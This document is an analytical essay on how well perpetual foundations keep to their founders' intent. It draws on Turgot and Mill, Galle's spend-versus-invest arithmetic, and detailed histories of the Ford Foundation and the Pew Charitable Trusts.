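Florino finds that Fleishman's advice on protecting donor intent largely repeats the Philanthropy Roundtable's. However, the Roundtable suggests that donors "strongly consider a sunset provision", which Fleishman thinks is unnecessary. A donor who agrees with Fleishman has to rely on a precise mission statement, well-chosen trustees and regular reviews of whether the grants still match the founder's intent.

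A mission statement works best against trustees who want to leave the field. Suppose a founder writes that the money must support programmes that let parents spend public education funds at private schools. Trustees who would rather fund an art museum can't easily do so, and an attorney general would have something definite to enforce. But the trustees could still back a voucher scheme with so many regulations that the founder would have hated it. The precise wording also becomes a burden if every state adopts vouchers or the movement finds a better idea. A broader statement, such as "to advance freedom in education", avoids that problem by letting trustees decide what freedom means. Searle tried to get round this with six pages of explanation that recorded his reasons as well as his rules.

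Trustees who share the founder's convictions can apply them to questions that no document covers. Bradley seems to have relied heavily on such trustees. InfluenceWatch's list of its board chairmen includes a president of *National Review*, the conservative magazine, and Art Pope, a North Carolina businessman known for funding conservative groups. A board like that is unlikely to change sides suddenly. But a founder picks only the first trustees. Each later group tends to look for people who resemble itself, so small differences can add up over several rounds of appointments, even if everyone chooses successors in good faith.

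Regular reviews are meant to catch this gradual change. Every five years, say, the board could compare its recent grants with the founder's letters and statement of purpose. A review may reveal a trend that no single grant would show, and it requires new trustees to read what the founder wrote. But the trustees would be judging their own grants. An outside reviewer would be more independent, though trustees can ignore one who has no power over them. If the founder gives the reviewer power to dismiss trustees or move the endowment elsewhere, someone must make sure that the reviewer's successors stay loyal.

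Turgot argued in *Fondation*, his 1757 article for Diderot's *Encyclopédie*, that inspectors would be prone to the same failings as a foundation's staff. If idleness stops the staff from doing their work, it will also stop the inspectors from exposing them, and if the trouble is money, the inspectors will want a share. He wrote that "supervisors themselves would need to be supervised", and he saw no end to this.

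### Turgot and Mill on the wishes of the dead

Turgot, an economist and royal official who later ran France's finances, wanted to discourage new foundations and to destroy "superstitious respect" for old ones. He began by doubting that founders knew what they were doing, arguing that they treated the symptoms of a problem and sometimes made it worse. He believed that free food and lodging for the poor rewarded idleness, and claimed that poverty was most widespread in the parts of Spain and Italy where charity was most plentiful. That claim proves little, since poor regions may attract more charity.

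Turgot's argument about what happens after the founder dies was stronger. He wrote that someone entering a hospital ward for the first time feels horror and pity, but those who work there every day hand out food and medicine mechanically and chat through the groans. He concluded that a founder's zeal can't pass from one generation of employees to the next, and that the secure income meant to protect the work removes the need to do it well. Inflation also hurt foundations that relied on fixed payments. Turgot observed that when a hospital's income shrank, it cut beds but kept paying its chaplains.

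Even a foundation that escaped all this would eventually no longer be needed. Europe was still covered with leper hospitals, although leprosy had almost vanished. Turgot preferred voluntary associations, whose members pay for a project while they can see it working and stop when the need has passed or the managers divert the money. He thought the government had every right to redirect the funds of existing foundations or abolish them, because short-sighted individuals should not "chain to their capricious wills" generations not yet born.

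John Stuart Mill, the English philosopher, agreed about the government's right but proposed a more careful rule. In *Corporation and Church Property*, Mill (1833) argued that a founder's control should be absolute during the founder's lifetime and for as long afterwards as a prudent person could foresee events. Any longer would "make the dead, judges of the exigencies of the living". He noticed that English law was inconsistent on this point. It let a landowner control his family's inheritance for only a short time after his death, on the grounds that he could not be relied on to know what would suit his descendants in thirty years, yet it let him dictate how schools should teach children in five hundred years.

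By 1869 Mill thought this argument had been won and had begun to worry about the opposite error. Some reformers now wanted to forbid private endowments for education or poor relief unless a public authority controlled them. In *Endowments*, Mill answered that society needed "variety, not uniformity" and that a majority would seldom pay for ideas it found odd. He gave the example of a man whom newspapers had mocked for leaving money for a hospital for sick animals. An endowment would protect such an experiment long enough for a fair trial. Mill proposed that the state leave a founder's wishes alone for fifty or a hundred years, or two to three generations, unless they clearly harmed the public. After that, the state could put the money to another lasting purpose.

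Neither Turgot nor Mill offers much support to the trustees of a modern foundation. Turgot wanted the foundations abolished, while Mill would have made trustees obey the founder for two or three generations and then let Parliament decide. Neither proposed that a private board should keep the endowment forever and decide for itself how to use it. Olin's plan of roughly 25 years is well within Mill's limit, and Mill's defence of unfashionable opinions applies fairly well to a small ideological foundation.

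### Evolving foundations and living donors

The modern defence of letting foundations change rests on trust in the donor's successors. Henry Pritchett, who ran one of the permanent institutions Andrew Carnegie endowed, recalled that Carnegie expected his trustees to have dull periods but was confident that, over generations, they would use the money wisely. Fleishman admires this attitude. He calls donors who close their foundations mainly out of distrust almost "graceless", and praises those who provide for the future even if the money goes to things they would not have chosen.

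That praise is in some tension with Fleishman's list of foundations that kept to their donors' intent. Soskis observes that citing such foundations seems to concede that donors are right to care about whether their intent is followed. Fleishman could answer that drift is both rare and forgivable, but donors who find it unforgivable will still want to know how rare it is.

Inside Philanthropy's *In Defense of the Forever Foundation* goes further and counts drift from a founder's views as a benefit. It argues that a living billionaire can choose causes almost alone, based on their own experience and interests, while an old foundation that has moved away from its founder's views can let people from more varied and less privileged backgrounds help decide where a great fortune goes. The article names Ford, Kellogg, Rockefeller and Carnegie as foundations that have moved from Gilded Age roots towards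 more liberal and progressive grantmaking, and suggests that they offset some of the power of today's donors.

Kellogg is thus an example of loyalty for Fleishman and of welcome change for Inside Philanthropy. Both descriptions can be true, since a foundation may keep to its founder's stated purpose, such as helping children, while its politics change a great deal. Kellogg's record would therefore not reassure a conservative donor much.

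Inside Philanthropy admits that this benefit is "in the eye of the beholder". A liberal who welcomes Ford's freedom to change must accept the same freedom for a board that moves to the right. The new trustees also aren't accountable to voters, and a board that picks its own members may be as narrow in its opinions as any billionaire, whatever its members' backgrounds. Permanent foundations could also reduce the variety that concerned Mill. If old foundations tend to adopt the views common among educated professionals of the day, they will offset the power of some living donors but leave fewer endowments supporting opinions those professionals dislike.

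### Two kinds of compounding

Permanent foundations can also give away far more money in total. Inside Philanthropy estimates that Henry and Edsel Ford left their foundation the equivalent of about $4 billion. The foundation has since made grants worth well over $50 billion in today's dollars, nearly $10 billion of it since 2006, and still has an endowment of around $16 billion. On these figures, it has given away more than twelve times the original gift and still holds four times that gift. Bradley has granted $1.4 billion since 1985 from a fund that began at under $300 million and now stands near $1 billion, although later gifts may account for some of that growth.

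The Ford figures make ordinary investing look more powerful than it is. If $4 billion earns 5 percent a year above inflation and the foundation spends only that, it can give $200 million a year indefinitely. Over 76 years, about the time from Henry Ford's death in 1947 to the early 2020s, the grants would total $15.2 billion. To pay out $50 billion and also grow steadily to $16 billion, the fund would have had to earn about 9.4 percent a year above inflation while spending 7.6 percent of its assets a year. American shares have returned closer to 7 percent over the long run. The $4 billion probably undervalues the gift, which consisted mostly of shares in a family company that had not yet sold stock to the public.

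Adding up grants across decades also automatically favours permanence. A foundation that gives away 5 percent of its original endowment each year will have given away the whole amount after 20 years and twice as much after 40, however little good the grants do. The useful comparison is between what those grants achieve and what the original endowment would have achieved if the trustees had spent it at the start.

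Galle (2016), in *Pay It Forward?*, makes that comparison in reply to Michael Klausner, a Stanford law professor. Klausner had argued that spending now beats investing only if the benefits of a grant last for ever and grow faster than the foundation's portfolio. Galle accepts the arithmetic but not the assumption that the foundation itself will last for ever. Few foundations anywhere are more than a hundred years old, and laws may change or managers may find a way to wind them up. So he gives both options a limited life:

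*value of investing = P × (1 + rᵢ)ⁿ*

*value of spending = P × (1 + rₛ)ᵐ*

Here *P* is the sum available today, *rᵢ* the yearly return on investments and *rₛ* the yearly rate at which the benefits of a grant grow. The foundation lasts *n* years, and the benefits keep growing for *m* years. If *n* and *m* are equal, the option with the higher rate is worth more. Over 50 years, $1 million invested at 5 percent becomes about $11.5 million, while a $1 million grant whose benefits grow at 6 percent would be worth about $18.4 million. If those benefits stopped growing after 40 years, they would be worth about $10.3 million, slightly less than the investment.

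Benefits can grow because people build on them. In Galle's example, paying for a patient's hospice bed helps that patient but does little for the future, whereas finding a better way to run hospices helps every later patient and gives other researchers something to improve. A professor who trains students, some of whom become professors themselves, might have a similar effect on a school of thought. Soskis mentions the Aaron Diamond Foundation, which put millions into AIDS research while spending itself down, when few others were funding that research. The work helped to produce protease inhibitors, the drugs that turned the epidemic around for patients who could get them.

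Galle uses one of Fleishman's arguments against him. If foundations are as good at experimenting and learning as Fleishman believes, each year they hold money back delays lessons that others could use. Galle also doesn't think that expertise requires an endowment, since a foundation that has learned something valuable should be able to persuade new donors to pay for it. He does see a case for saving for recessions and other emergencies, provided the trustees may spend freely when one occurs.

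Galle also expects the best opportunities to become scarcer relative to the money available for them. In his data, investment earnings and new gifts together added about 18 percent a year, after inflation, to the money private foundations could spend. Foundations that had received no recent gifts still paid out only about 5 percent. If foundations fund their best projects first, later money has to go to weaker ones, so they should spend more now and let new donors replace what they spend. This argument is stronger for philanthropy as a whole than for a small movement, which might receive none of the new donors' money.

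The weak point in Galle's case is *rₛ*, the rate at which a grant's benefits grow, because nobody can measure it, whereas a finance committee can report its investment return to a decimal place. Soskis considers the skepticism about compounding social returns one of the better parts of Fleishman's book. But the same uncertainty applies to money that a foundation keeps. Apart from any good its investments do, an endowment helps the founder's cause only through later grants, which future board members will choose.

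## The Ford Foundation and its founding family

Conservative writers who warn donors about drift usually cite the Ford Foundation. In their account, a great industrialist leaves his fortune to charity, liberal professionals take it over, and his grandson resigns in protest. This is mostly true, but the grandson had given up the family's control himself, and neither Henry Ford nor his son Edsel left a clear statement of how they wanted the money used.

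### A foundation that kept a company in the family

Edsel Ford, then president of the Ford Motor Company, set up the foundation in January 1936 with $25,000. Its charter allowed spending on "scientific, educational and charitable purposes, all for the public welfare", which covers almost anything a foundation can legally do. The family's lawyers filed the three-page incorporation papers without any announcement (Place, 2023, *Ford Foundation Is Established*). When reporters found out from a state official, Edsel told them that the foundation's scope would be small and that he didn't expect it to grow.

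Taxes explain the timing of the foundation's creation. Congress had just raised the top rate of estate tax to 70 percent, on estates above $50 million. The Fords' wealth was mostly in their company, so their heirs would have had to sell shares to pay the tax and would probably have lost control of the company. Shares left to charity were exempt, so the family split the stock into two classes. According to Financial History (2017), the foundation's portion was 3,089,908 nonvoting shares, about 18 for every voting share, which gave it no say in running the company. The family and its interests owned all 172,645 voting shares.

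If the Fords mainly wanted to keep the votes, they may not have cared much how trustees spent the dividends. But they did have charitable interests in the Detroit area. Until 1950 the foundation gave about $1 million a year, mostly to Detroit institutions the family already supported, including the Henry Ford Hospital, the city's art institute and symphony, and a history museum with an open-air village. Henry Ford's personal gifts followed a similar pattern. Historian Martin Morse Wooster's *Joel Fleishman Muddies the Waters of Philanthropic History* (Capital Research Center, 2018) cites an estimate that Ford gave away $37.6 million in his lifetime, about a third of his income, and that the hospital and the museum complex received the most support.

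### How the family gave up control

Edsel died in 1943 and Henry in 1947. Their bequests made the foundation the largest in the world, and Edsel's eldest son, Henry Ford II, took charge of it while in his twenties. In 1948 he signed a document renouncing the family's control, under which he and his brother Benson would have two votes on a board of 16. He explained to a congressional committee in 1952 that with so much money at stake it would "hardly be right for one family" to decide how to spend it.

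Also in 1948, he asked Rowan Gaither, a California lawyer who chaired the RAND Corporation, a military research organisation, to study what the foundation should do with its inheritance. Gaither's seven-member committee proposed an international foundation with five aims:

- world peace and a world order of law and justice
- allegiance to the principles of freedom and democracy
- stable economies in which democratic goals could be achieved
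- better and more equal education
- more knowledge of what influences human conduct

The trustees approved the Gaither report unanimously in 1949, according to the Ford Foundation. (Wooster gives 1953, the year Gaither became the foundation's president.) Nothing in the five aims favoured Detroit or its hospital. The committee wanted healthy economies, but it didn't ask the foundation to defend free enterprise, as Olin later asked his own foundation to do. Place traces the aims to the interests of Henry Ford, his wife Clara and Edsel. That is plausible for education, and even for peace, since Henry Ford had chartered a ship in 1915 to take peace campaigners to Europe. But the aims led to very different grants from those the family had been making.

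The foundation moved its base to New York in 1953. A year later it decided to sell a third of its Ford shares, because its income came entirely from dividends, which were too uncertain to plan grants around. The New York Stock Exchange objected to shares without votes, so the family had to give up its exclusive voting rights. The foundation's finance committee met almost 20 times in 1954 to study the sale and what the family should get in return. The shares reached the public in 1956, and by 1974 the foundation had sold all its Ford stock, according to Unlocking the Airwaves' *Ford Foundation*. Without the stock, the foundation no longer served the founders' purpose of sheltering the company.

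Henry Ford II came to regret giving up control. Fleishman quotes a 1973 oral history interview in which Ford called himself "stupid as a young kid" for not seeing what would happen. "We lost control the minute we started to enlarge the Board", he said. In the same interview he said he had thought the Gaither report was good at the time and still did. He was therefore complaining about who made the decisions, and still agreed with the purposes that he and the other trustees had adopted in 1949.

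### The grants that angered conservatives

In the 1950s the foundation mostly supported universities, research and overseas development, and people on both the left and the right disliked some of its work. The angriest disputes came after 1966, when McGeorge Bundy, a former US national security adviser, became the foundation's president. That August he called full equality for Black Americans the country's most urgent domestic concern. In a history based on the foundation's records, the Rockefeller Archive Center calculates that grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5 percent of domestic programme spending in 1965 to 40 percent in 1970.

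Most of this money went to long-established organisations, above all the National Urban League, which worked on jobs, training and housing. A much smaller grant, $475,000 in 1967 to the Cleveland chapter of the Congress of Racial Equality, caused the worst trouble. The chapter, part of a more militant group, used some of the money to register voters in Black neighbourhoods. Months later Carl Stokes was elected mayor of Cleveland, the first Black mayor of a major American city, and critics accused the foundation of swinging the vote. Members of Congress questioned Bundy about the grant in the 1969 hearings on foundations. Grants to former aides of Robert Kennedy after his assassination caused another uproar. In an interview for *Mid life crisis at the Ford* (Winfrey, 1977), Bundy conceded that the foundation had done a poor job of explaining both the Cleveland grant and the grants to Kennedy's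 aides.

After the Cleveland affair, the foundation put more of its civil rights money into lawsuits. By 1976 it had spent nearly $31 million on public-interest law, helping to build organisations that brought test cases on behalf of minorities, women, consumers and the environment. Staff liked test cases because a single ruling could affect large groups of people, whereas housing programmes were expensive. Henry Ford II disliked these law firms, among other programmes.

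The foundation's internal papers give little sign that its staff wanted to overthrow capitalism. A 1967 paper on militant civil rights groups proposed to help them fashion "rational, goal-oriented programs of constructive action", and in the late 1960s the foundation began investing in minority-owned businesses. The historian Karen Ferguson criticises the foundation from the left for trying to domesticate Black Power. Henry Ford II came closer to accusing the trustees of doing very little to promote capitalism, which would be possible even if they accepted it.

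The Ford family's sharpest quarrel with the foundation was over funding for the Henry Ford Hospital, which served poor patients in a part of Detroit that had suffered badly since the 1967 riots. Wooster, relying on a family biography by Peter Collier and David Horowitz, says that Benson Ford asked the foundation for help three times around 1973 without success. Bundy told Henry Ford II that hospitals were not part of the programme. Henry's wife, Cristina, then reminded Bundy that "the old man" had left the foundation three billion dollars and "gave it to you instead of his own children".

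The foundation eventually granted $100 million, and Bundy made clear there would be no more. Another trustee, quoted in Capital Research Center's *Ford Abandons Detroit*, asked whether any other hospital had received that much. His question was fair, because the foundation approved only $127 million in grants in all of 1976. Cristina Ford's version of the bequest also omits the tax. The heirs kept the voting shares, and the gift to the foundation let them keep control of the company.

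### The letter of December 1976

Henry Ford II resigned after 33 years in a letter to his fellow trustees dated 11 December 1976. The letter surprised them and made several complaints besides the famous one. He wrote that the foundation was working on as many problems as it had a decade or more earlier, with half the income, and that he suspected it was spread too thin on some of them to be effective. He saw the staff turning inward and warned against a "not invented here" attitude that closed the foundation to new thinking. Time magazine reported that he thought the public had a "blurred" idea of the foundation. He wrote that he took pride in it, but that it had also been a source of "frustration and sometimes plain irritation".

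The complaint about old programmes had some basis. The foundation had been spending $10 million a month more than it earned when share prices fell, and within 12 months its assets dropped from $3.1 billion to $1.7 billion. According to Winfrey, the trustees, including Henry Ford II, considered closing it before deciding to cut grants and staff by nearly half over four years. In 1976 it still spent $159.4 million while earning $86.4 million. One programme officer told Winfrey that there should be half as many programmes.

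Ford was more pointed about capitalism. He called the foundation "a creature of capitalism" and said it was hard to find any recognition of this in what it did. He found even less understanding of it in many of the institutions the foundation funded, particularly the universities. But he said he was not the kind of tycoon who thinks every foundation official is a socialist. He asked the trustees to consider how the foundation might "strengthen and improve its progenitor", and elsewhere in the letter he praised the foundation's "magnificent record of achievement".

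The *New York Times* reported the resignation on its front page on 12 January 1977, under a headline about appreciating capitalism. Soskis, in Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords*, thinks this coverage turned a letter of assorted grievances into a symbol of the conflict between big foundations and free enterprise. Olin and Simon also read the letter that way. The foundation hardly responded. Winfrey found that its officers discussed the letter at length but reached no consensus, and that many said Ford should have stayed on the board if he felt so strongly. Bundy praised Ford for broadening the board so that it would not do only what Ford liked.

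Ford sounded more bitter after he left. In a 1978 interview quoted by Capital Research Center, he said he wished he had divided the foundation in three, with one third going to the hospital, another to the museum and village, and the last remaining as a smaller foundation that "wouldn't have gotten into so many different kinds of things". He added that it would be fine by him if the foundation spent itself out of existence. On a tape from the 1980s, he said he had "made a big mistake" and that the foundation had got out of control and stayed that way.

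### Betrayal, neglect or neither

Wooster, who wrote a history of donor intent, sees the resignation as proof that the foundation had drifted from the goals and ideas of both Henry Ford II and his grandfather. *A History of Mission Drift* (2007), a notice of his book in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, summarizes his broader argument that people who make great fortunes tend to be conservative or libertarian, while the heirs and executives who inherit control of those fortunes tend to be liberal or socialist.

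Adam Meyerson, a former president of the Philanthropy Roundtable, blamed the founders, calling Ford one of the best examples of "donor neglect". *Protecting Your Legacy* (Florino and Bass, 2020), a Roundtable guidebook, develops the idea, pointing out that Henry and Edsel left no clear directives and that Henry Ford II made things worse by giving up the family's control. It contrasts them with the tobacco and power magnate James Buchanan Duke, whose 1924 trust deed limited his endowment to North and South Carolina, named the causes it should support, and set the percentage for each. Duke also explained why he had chosen them. His trustees still read the whole deed aloud once a year, and their grants largely follow his percentages.

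Fleishman rejects both accounts. Besides his point that the founders had put no concrete intent on record, he denies that Henry Ford II neglected the foundation, since Ford appointed the Gaither committee and had a dominant role in choosing the foundation's leaders. He also thinks Ford would not have stayed so long if his disagreements had mattered more to him than the foundation's achievements. Fleishman reads the letter and the 1973 interview as "donor remorse", the regret of a man who had given away control and could not get it back.

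Wooster replied that Fleishman had ignored the hospital, a dispute that Wooster considered to be about donor intent and a major reason for the resignation. (He also attributes the phrase "donor neglect" to Fleishman, who was quoting Meyerson to disagree with him.) The hospital is Wooster's best evidence, because Henry Ford had supported it generously and the foundation's president refused to. But it is evidence about loyalty to Detroit and its institutions much more than about free enterprise, and Ford's 1978 plan for dividing the foundation didn't set aside a share for defending capitalism.

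Fleishman is right about the founders' written instructions. The 1936 charter equally permits a hospital in Detroit, a voter drive in Cleveland and a law firm in Washington, so no grant that has angered conservatives clearly breaks its terms. But he goes too far in concluding that the foundation had nothing to depart from. The founders' gifts show what they cared about, and by that standard the foundation did drift. Capital Research Center found that the foundation's 2005 grants to organisations in Detroit came to $698,000, less than half of what it gave to a single liberal think tank in Washington.

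It is harder to say whether the foundation abandoned Henry Ford's politics. He believed in private business, but there is little evidence that he wanted a foundation to argue for it. He was also an eccentric conservative who campaigned for peace during the First World War and whose newspaper published a long series of antisemitic articles in the 1920s, so few people would want trustees to follow all his opinions. A critic who judges the foundation by Ford's views has to decide which of them count, and conservative critics have mostly chosen his belief in private business, which they share.

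The timing also weakens the story of a liberal takeover. The largest change in the foundation's work came in 1949, when a board led by Henry Ford II, the founder's grandson, adopted the Gaither report. Wooster himself writes that Ford supported most of what the foundation did in its early years and began to worry about his position only after he gave up the chairmanship in 1956. Professional staff and outside trustees later took the foundation further than he liked, but he had invited them in and explained his reasons to Congress.

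"Donor neglect" is therefore the most accurate short description of what Henry and Edsel did, though it implies that they had a purpose and neglected to write it down. They may have cared more about the company. The Ford Foundation is a good warning to ideological donors against leaving vague instructions and giving up family control. It can't show what happens to a foundation whose founder states his political aims clearly, because the Fords never stated any.

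### Detroit and the family's return

For nearly 40 years the family and the foundation had little to do with each other. They began working together again when Detroit filed for bankruptcy in 2013. The foundation promised $125 million, at $12.5 million a year, towards the Grand Bargain, a settlement in which funders put up nearly $400 million to protect city workers' pensions and the art institute's collection. The foundation opened a Detroit office in 2017. In 2019 it announced that Henry Ford III, a grandson of Henry Ford II, had joined its board, and said it was giving more than $30 million a year in and around the city. That is over 40 times the 2005 figure, though the 2005 figure covers only the city itself.

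Edsel B. Ford II, a son of Henry Ford II, and Darren Walker, the foundation's president from 2013 to 2025, later jointly described the reconciliation in *The real story of how the Ford family and Ford Foundation ended their estrangement*. By their account, the foundation invested nearly $380 million in Detroit and its institutions over the decade. They acknowledged that the breach had left some of the family feeling alienated from its legacy, and they don't claim to agree on every issue.

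The foundation did not change its politics to suit its conservative critics. In a 2015 essay on wealth, Walker quoted Henry Ford II's phrase "a creature of capitalism" to support the foundation's new focus on inequality. Ford had asked the trustees to strengthen and improve the economic system, and Walker argued that this meant a better safety net and a fairer chance for people outside the top 10 percent. Ford's words can be read that way, but it is hard to believe he meant that when he complained about the staff. Capital Research Center counted at least $50 million in grants that year to left-wing political and economic policy groups, about a tenth of the foundation's annual giving.

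Heather Gerken, an election law scholar and former dean of Yale Law School, succeeded Walker in late 2025. In April 2026 the Ford Foundation announced another $60 million for work on democracy, and in October Gerken reorganised its grantmaking around seven areas. *The $18 billion Ford Foundation is getting its biggest overhaul since 2015* (Lake, 2026) reports that the foundation expects to make about $700 million in grants in 2027. The new strategy is meant to counter autocracy as well as inequality by funding work on the rule of law, civil rights, effective government and reliable information. Luttig, a retired federal judge appointed by a Republican president, welcomed the strategy in *The Ford Foundation and Its President Heather Gerken Answer America’s Call* (2026).

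Gerken has promised a strictly nonpartisan approach. *Heather Gerken is Flipping the Script at the Ford Foundation* connects her agenda to the period of the Gaither report, when the trustees declared that the foundation's purpose was to advance "the ideals and principles of democracy". The foundation has drifted much less from that purpose, which Henry Ford II helped to set and never disowned, than its critics suggest. The new strategy may bring it closer still, though that would not reassure a donor who wanted the Ford fortune to promote free markets.

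## The Pew trusts after the founders

The Pew Charitable Trusts are a group of seven trusts in Philadelphia that one family endowed with oil money. Fleishman's defence of Ford, that its founders recorded no concrete intent, does not work for all of them, because J. Howard Pew wrote in some detail that his trust should teach Americans to value free markets and distrust big government. About twenty years after he died, the group had stopped giving to conservative organisations. But his trust held only a small part of the family's charitable money, so critics claim too much when they apply his instructions to everything Pew does.

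### Four siblings and seven trusts

Joseph Newton Pew founded the Sun Oil Company, and his sons J. Howard and Joseph Jr. turned it into a major corporation. In 1948 the brothers and their sisters, Mary Ethel Pew and Mabel Pew Myrin, set up the Pew Memorial Foundation in memory of their parents. According to Fiero's *The Pew Charitable Trusts*, a history of the organisation, the foundation began with 880,000 Sun Oil shares that paid $880,000 a year in dividends. The family followed a biblical instruction to give in secret, so the foundation made its grants anonymously. Its first grants included $30,000 for the American Red Cross and $95,000 for a cancer research institute.

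In 1956 the family created the Glenmede Trust Company to manage the money and employ a small staff. The foundation became the Pew Memorial Trust the next year. Six more trusts followed, some of which began only when a founder died. All seven now pay their distributions to a single charity. The payments listed in Grantable's *The Pew Charitable Trusts* are a good guide to the trusts' relative sizes.

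| Trust | Began | Origin | Paid to Pew in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Memorial Trust | 1948, renamed 1957 | All four siblings | $166.4 million | 66% |
| J. Howard Pew Freedom Trust | 1957 | J. Howard | $34.2 million | 14% |
| Mabel Pew Myrin Trust | 1957, active from 1972 | Mabel | $21.0 million | 8% |
| J.N. Pew Jr. Charitable Trust | 1963 | Memorial to Joseph Jr. | $16.5 million | 7% |
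| Medical Trust | 1979 | Mary Ethel's legacy | $10.2 million | 4% |
| Mary Anderson Trust | 1957 | Named after their mother | $2.3 million | 1% |
| Knollbrook Trust | 1965 | Named after J. Howard's home | $0.4 million | under 1% |

The siblings had different interests. J. Howard cared most about the Presbyterian church, free enterprise and Grove City College, where he had studied. Joseph Jr. raised money for Republican candidates, owned a farming magazine and suggested the foundation's programme for Black colleges. Mary Ethel was particularly interested in the Red Cross. Mabel founded a village where people with developmental disabilities could live and work. Even Wooster, Pew's most persistent critic, writes in Capital Research Center's *Pew Charitable Trusts CEO Rebecca Rimel Announces Retirement* (2019) that all the founders were Republicans but only the two brothers were conservatives.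 InfluenceWatch, which shares his view of Pew, calls most of the trusts' charters vague.

### What J. Howard Pew wrote down

The charter of the Freedom Trust was anything but vague. Philanthropy Roundtable's *J. Howard Pew* reproduces a long passage in which he gave the trust three aims:

- to acquaint Americans with "the evils of bureaucracy", the need for limited government and the false promises of socialism
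- to explain the value of a free market, the dangers of inflation and the harm that government controls do
- to promote the belief that Christianity and freedom depend on each other

These aims would cover a pamphlet on inflation, a free-market think tank or a seminary that taught the right doctrine. They would cover an orchestra or a campaign for stricter air pollution rules only on a very broad reading. J. Howard's life leaves little doubt about what he meant. He attacked the New Deal as a "government cartel", helped fund the American Enterprise Institute, and paid for a newsletter on Christian economics that went to 180,000 ministers twice a month.

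The family also tried to control who would interpret its wishes. Glenmede's twelve-member board had a succession agreement intended to preserve the founders' vision, and nine of its first members were major Sun Oil shareholders. J. Howard therefore had two of the main safeguards that defenders of permanent foundations recommend: a clear statement of purpose and trustees who knew him. When he died in 1971, nearly all of his remaining $100 million went to the Freedom Trust. The other trusts held about $900 million at the time.

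### From answering requests to designing programmes

The founders' first successors were people they knew. Robert Dunlop, who replaced J. Howard as head of the grants committee, had also followed him as president of Sun Oil. Philanthropy Roundtable accepts that the trustees honoured the Freedom Trust's charter "to the letter" for a few years, and says the erosion began in 1977.

Changes in federal tax law in effect forced Glenmede to sell some of its shares and reinvest for a higher return, which left the committee with far more money to give away. Annual grants rose from $9.4 million in 1970 to $49.6 million in 1978. The family had mostly supported organisations it already knew, but in March 1979, the year the last founder died, the committee decided to also start its own projects and hire consultants to advise it.

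The new method began in health. Staff and advisers picked a problem, appointed a panel of experts, invited proposals and paid outside institutions to do the work. One of the first results was a programme for young biomedical scientists, which J. Howard would probably not have objected to. But the method changed who had influence. A conservative college that once needed only to write to a trustee who remembered J. Howard now had to fit a programme that somebody else had designed.

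New leaders took this much further. Thomas Langfitt, a former neurosurgeon, became president in 1986, succeeding a man with a background in accounting. About a year and a half later, Detjen reported in *Changes At Pew Charitable Trusts* that Rebecca Rimel, a former nurse and medical school teacher, had replaced a former oil executive as executive director. He described the older organisation as "wealthy but parochial", with a reputation for large grants to conservative groups. According to InfluenceWatch, Langfitt dismissed 95 percent of the staff. Rimel told a magazine in 1991 that she would like to "reinfuse the idealism of the Sixties" into the trusts' work. She became president in 1994 and announced her retirement 25 years later.

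### What happened to the grants

In a 1995 count for Capital Research Center, Robert Lerner and Althea Nagai found that Pew's political grants to conservative organisations fell from $2.4 million in 1981 to nothing in 1993, then rose to $150,000 in 1994. Liberal groups were getting three times as much as conservative ones by 1986 and forty times as much by 1994.

The forty-to-one ratio probably covers only a small share of Pew's grants. Forty times $150,000 is $6 million, and Pew had given away almost $167 million the year before, so well over nine-tenths of its grant money probably went to groups that Lerner and Nagai put in neither camp. Conservative groups' share was also small in 1981. It was under 5 percent if Pew gave away at least as much that year as in 1978, although the count may leave out churches and religious colleges that J. Howard would have considered part of the same cause.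 Wooster describes the old trusts as largely funding conservative causes and Philadelphia charities, which is much more accurate for the charities than for the conservative causes.

Pew's retreat from Philadelphia is easier to measure. The city's nonprofits received 56 percent of Pew's grants in 1980, 23 percent in 1991 and 20 percent in 2017. When Mabel's granddaughter asked for a grant to the village Mabel had founded, nobody returned her calls. She told the *Philadelphia Inquirer* that after so much staff turnover, many people at Pew didn't know her name. Pew had drifted from the founders' general outlook, and this affected the sisters' causes as well as J. Howard's.

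Pew became a major funder of environmental campaigns in the 1990s. It expected to spend $22.5 million on them in 1997. Wooster (2002), in *Nation's Leading Foundations Violate Donor Intent*, puts the figure for 2000 at $52 million, equal to about a fifth of Pew's total grants in 1999. Some of the money supported air pollution rules that the oil industry fought, and some went to a campaign to limit logging in national forests. Pew also spent $40.1 million between 1994 and 2004 promoting tighter regulation of campaign finance.

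In the year to June 2024, Pew spent $248 million on public policy, $46 million on civic life and $41 million on informing the public, mainly through the Pew Research Center, its polling organisation (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2025). J. Howard might have approved of some of Pew's policy work, such as the research that supported a 2017 Pennsylvania law limiting traditional pensions for future state employees. A coalition that defends public pensions has complained about Pew's influence.

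### Becoming a public charity

In 2003 Pew won permission to stop being a private foundation. American tax law is more lenient with charities funded by a range of donors, on the theory that they have to answer to those donors. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Big Change Afoot at Pew Trusts* (2003) explains that Pew qualified because the tax authorities counted each of the seven trusts as a separate donor. Pew also promised to raise money from others and to appoint up to four new board members. Two Pennsylvania courts approved the plan.

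On 1 January 2004 the seven trusts became "supporting organisations", which exist to fund a particular charity, in this case a new one called The Pew Charitable Trusts. The new charity could lobby, raise money and run its own programmes more freely than a foundation could. It also replaced the trusts' old grantmaking areas, which included religion, with three broader ones called information, policy and civic life. In Education Week's *Pew Seeks Flexibility Through New 'Public Charity' Status* (2003), Rimel said it was hard to imagine another foundation "being dealt the same deck".

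Pablo Eisenberg, a veteran critic of foundations, called the decision "legal gimmickry" in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Pew’s Shift to Charity Status Goes Against What Is Best for the Public* (2003). He argued that all the money had come from one family, which would still control the board. Rimel replied in the Chronicle's *Change in Pew’s Structure Is in the Public Interest* (2004) that Pew had met a test set by Congress, that it had told the courts and the attorney general it would not reduce its charitable support, and that the family would soon be a minority on its board.

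### Wooster against Rimel

Eisenberg thought the family had too much power over Pew. In October 2007 Wooster made nearly the opposite complaint in *Foundation Watch*, a Capital Research Center publication. He wrote that after the founders died, the people who took over their funds "did not share their values and beliefs and had no ties to them".

Capital Research Center's *A Letter from Pew's Rebecca Rimel* (2007) printed her reply in full. She wrote that if Wooster had done his homework, he would have known that the board's chairman was J. Howard Pew II and that the chairman's brother was also a director. Six descendants of the founders sat on the board. "'No ties'? I don't think so!" she wrote. The board list that Pew Charitable Trusts (2007) published that summer is consistent with this. It has twelve members, five of them named Pew, so the sixth descendant presumably had another surname.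 Descendants therefore held half the seats, although Rimel had said in 2004 that the family would be a minority.

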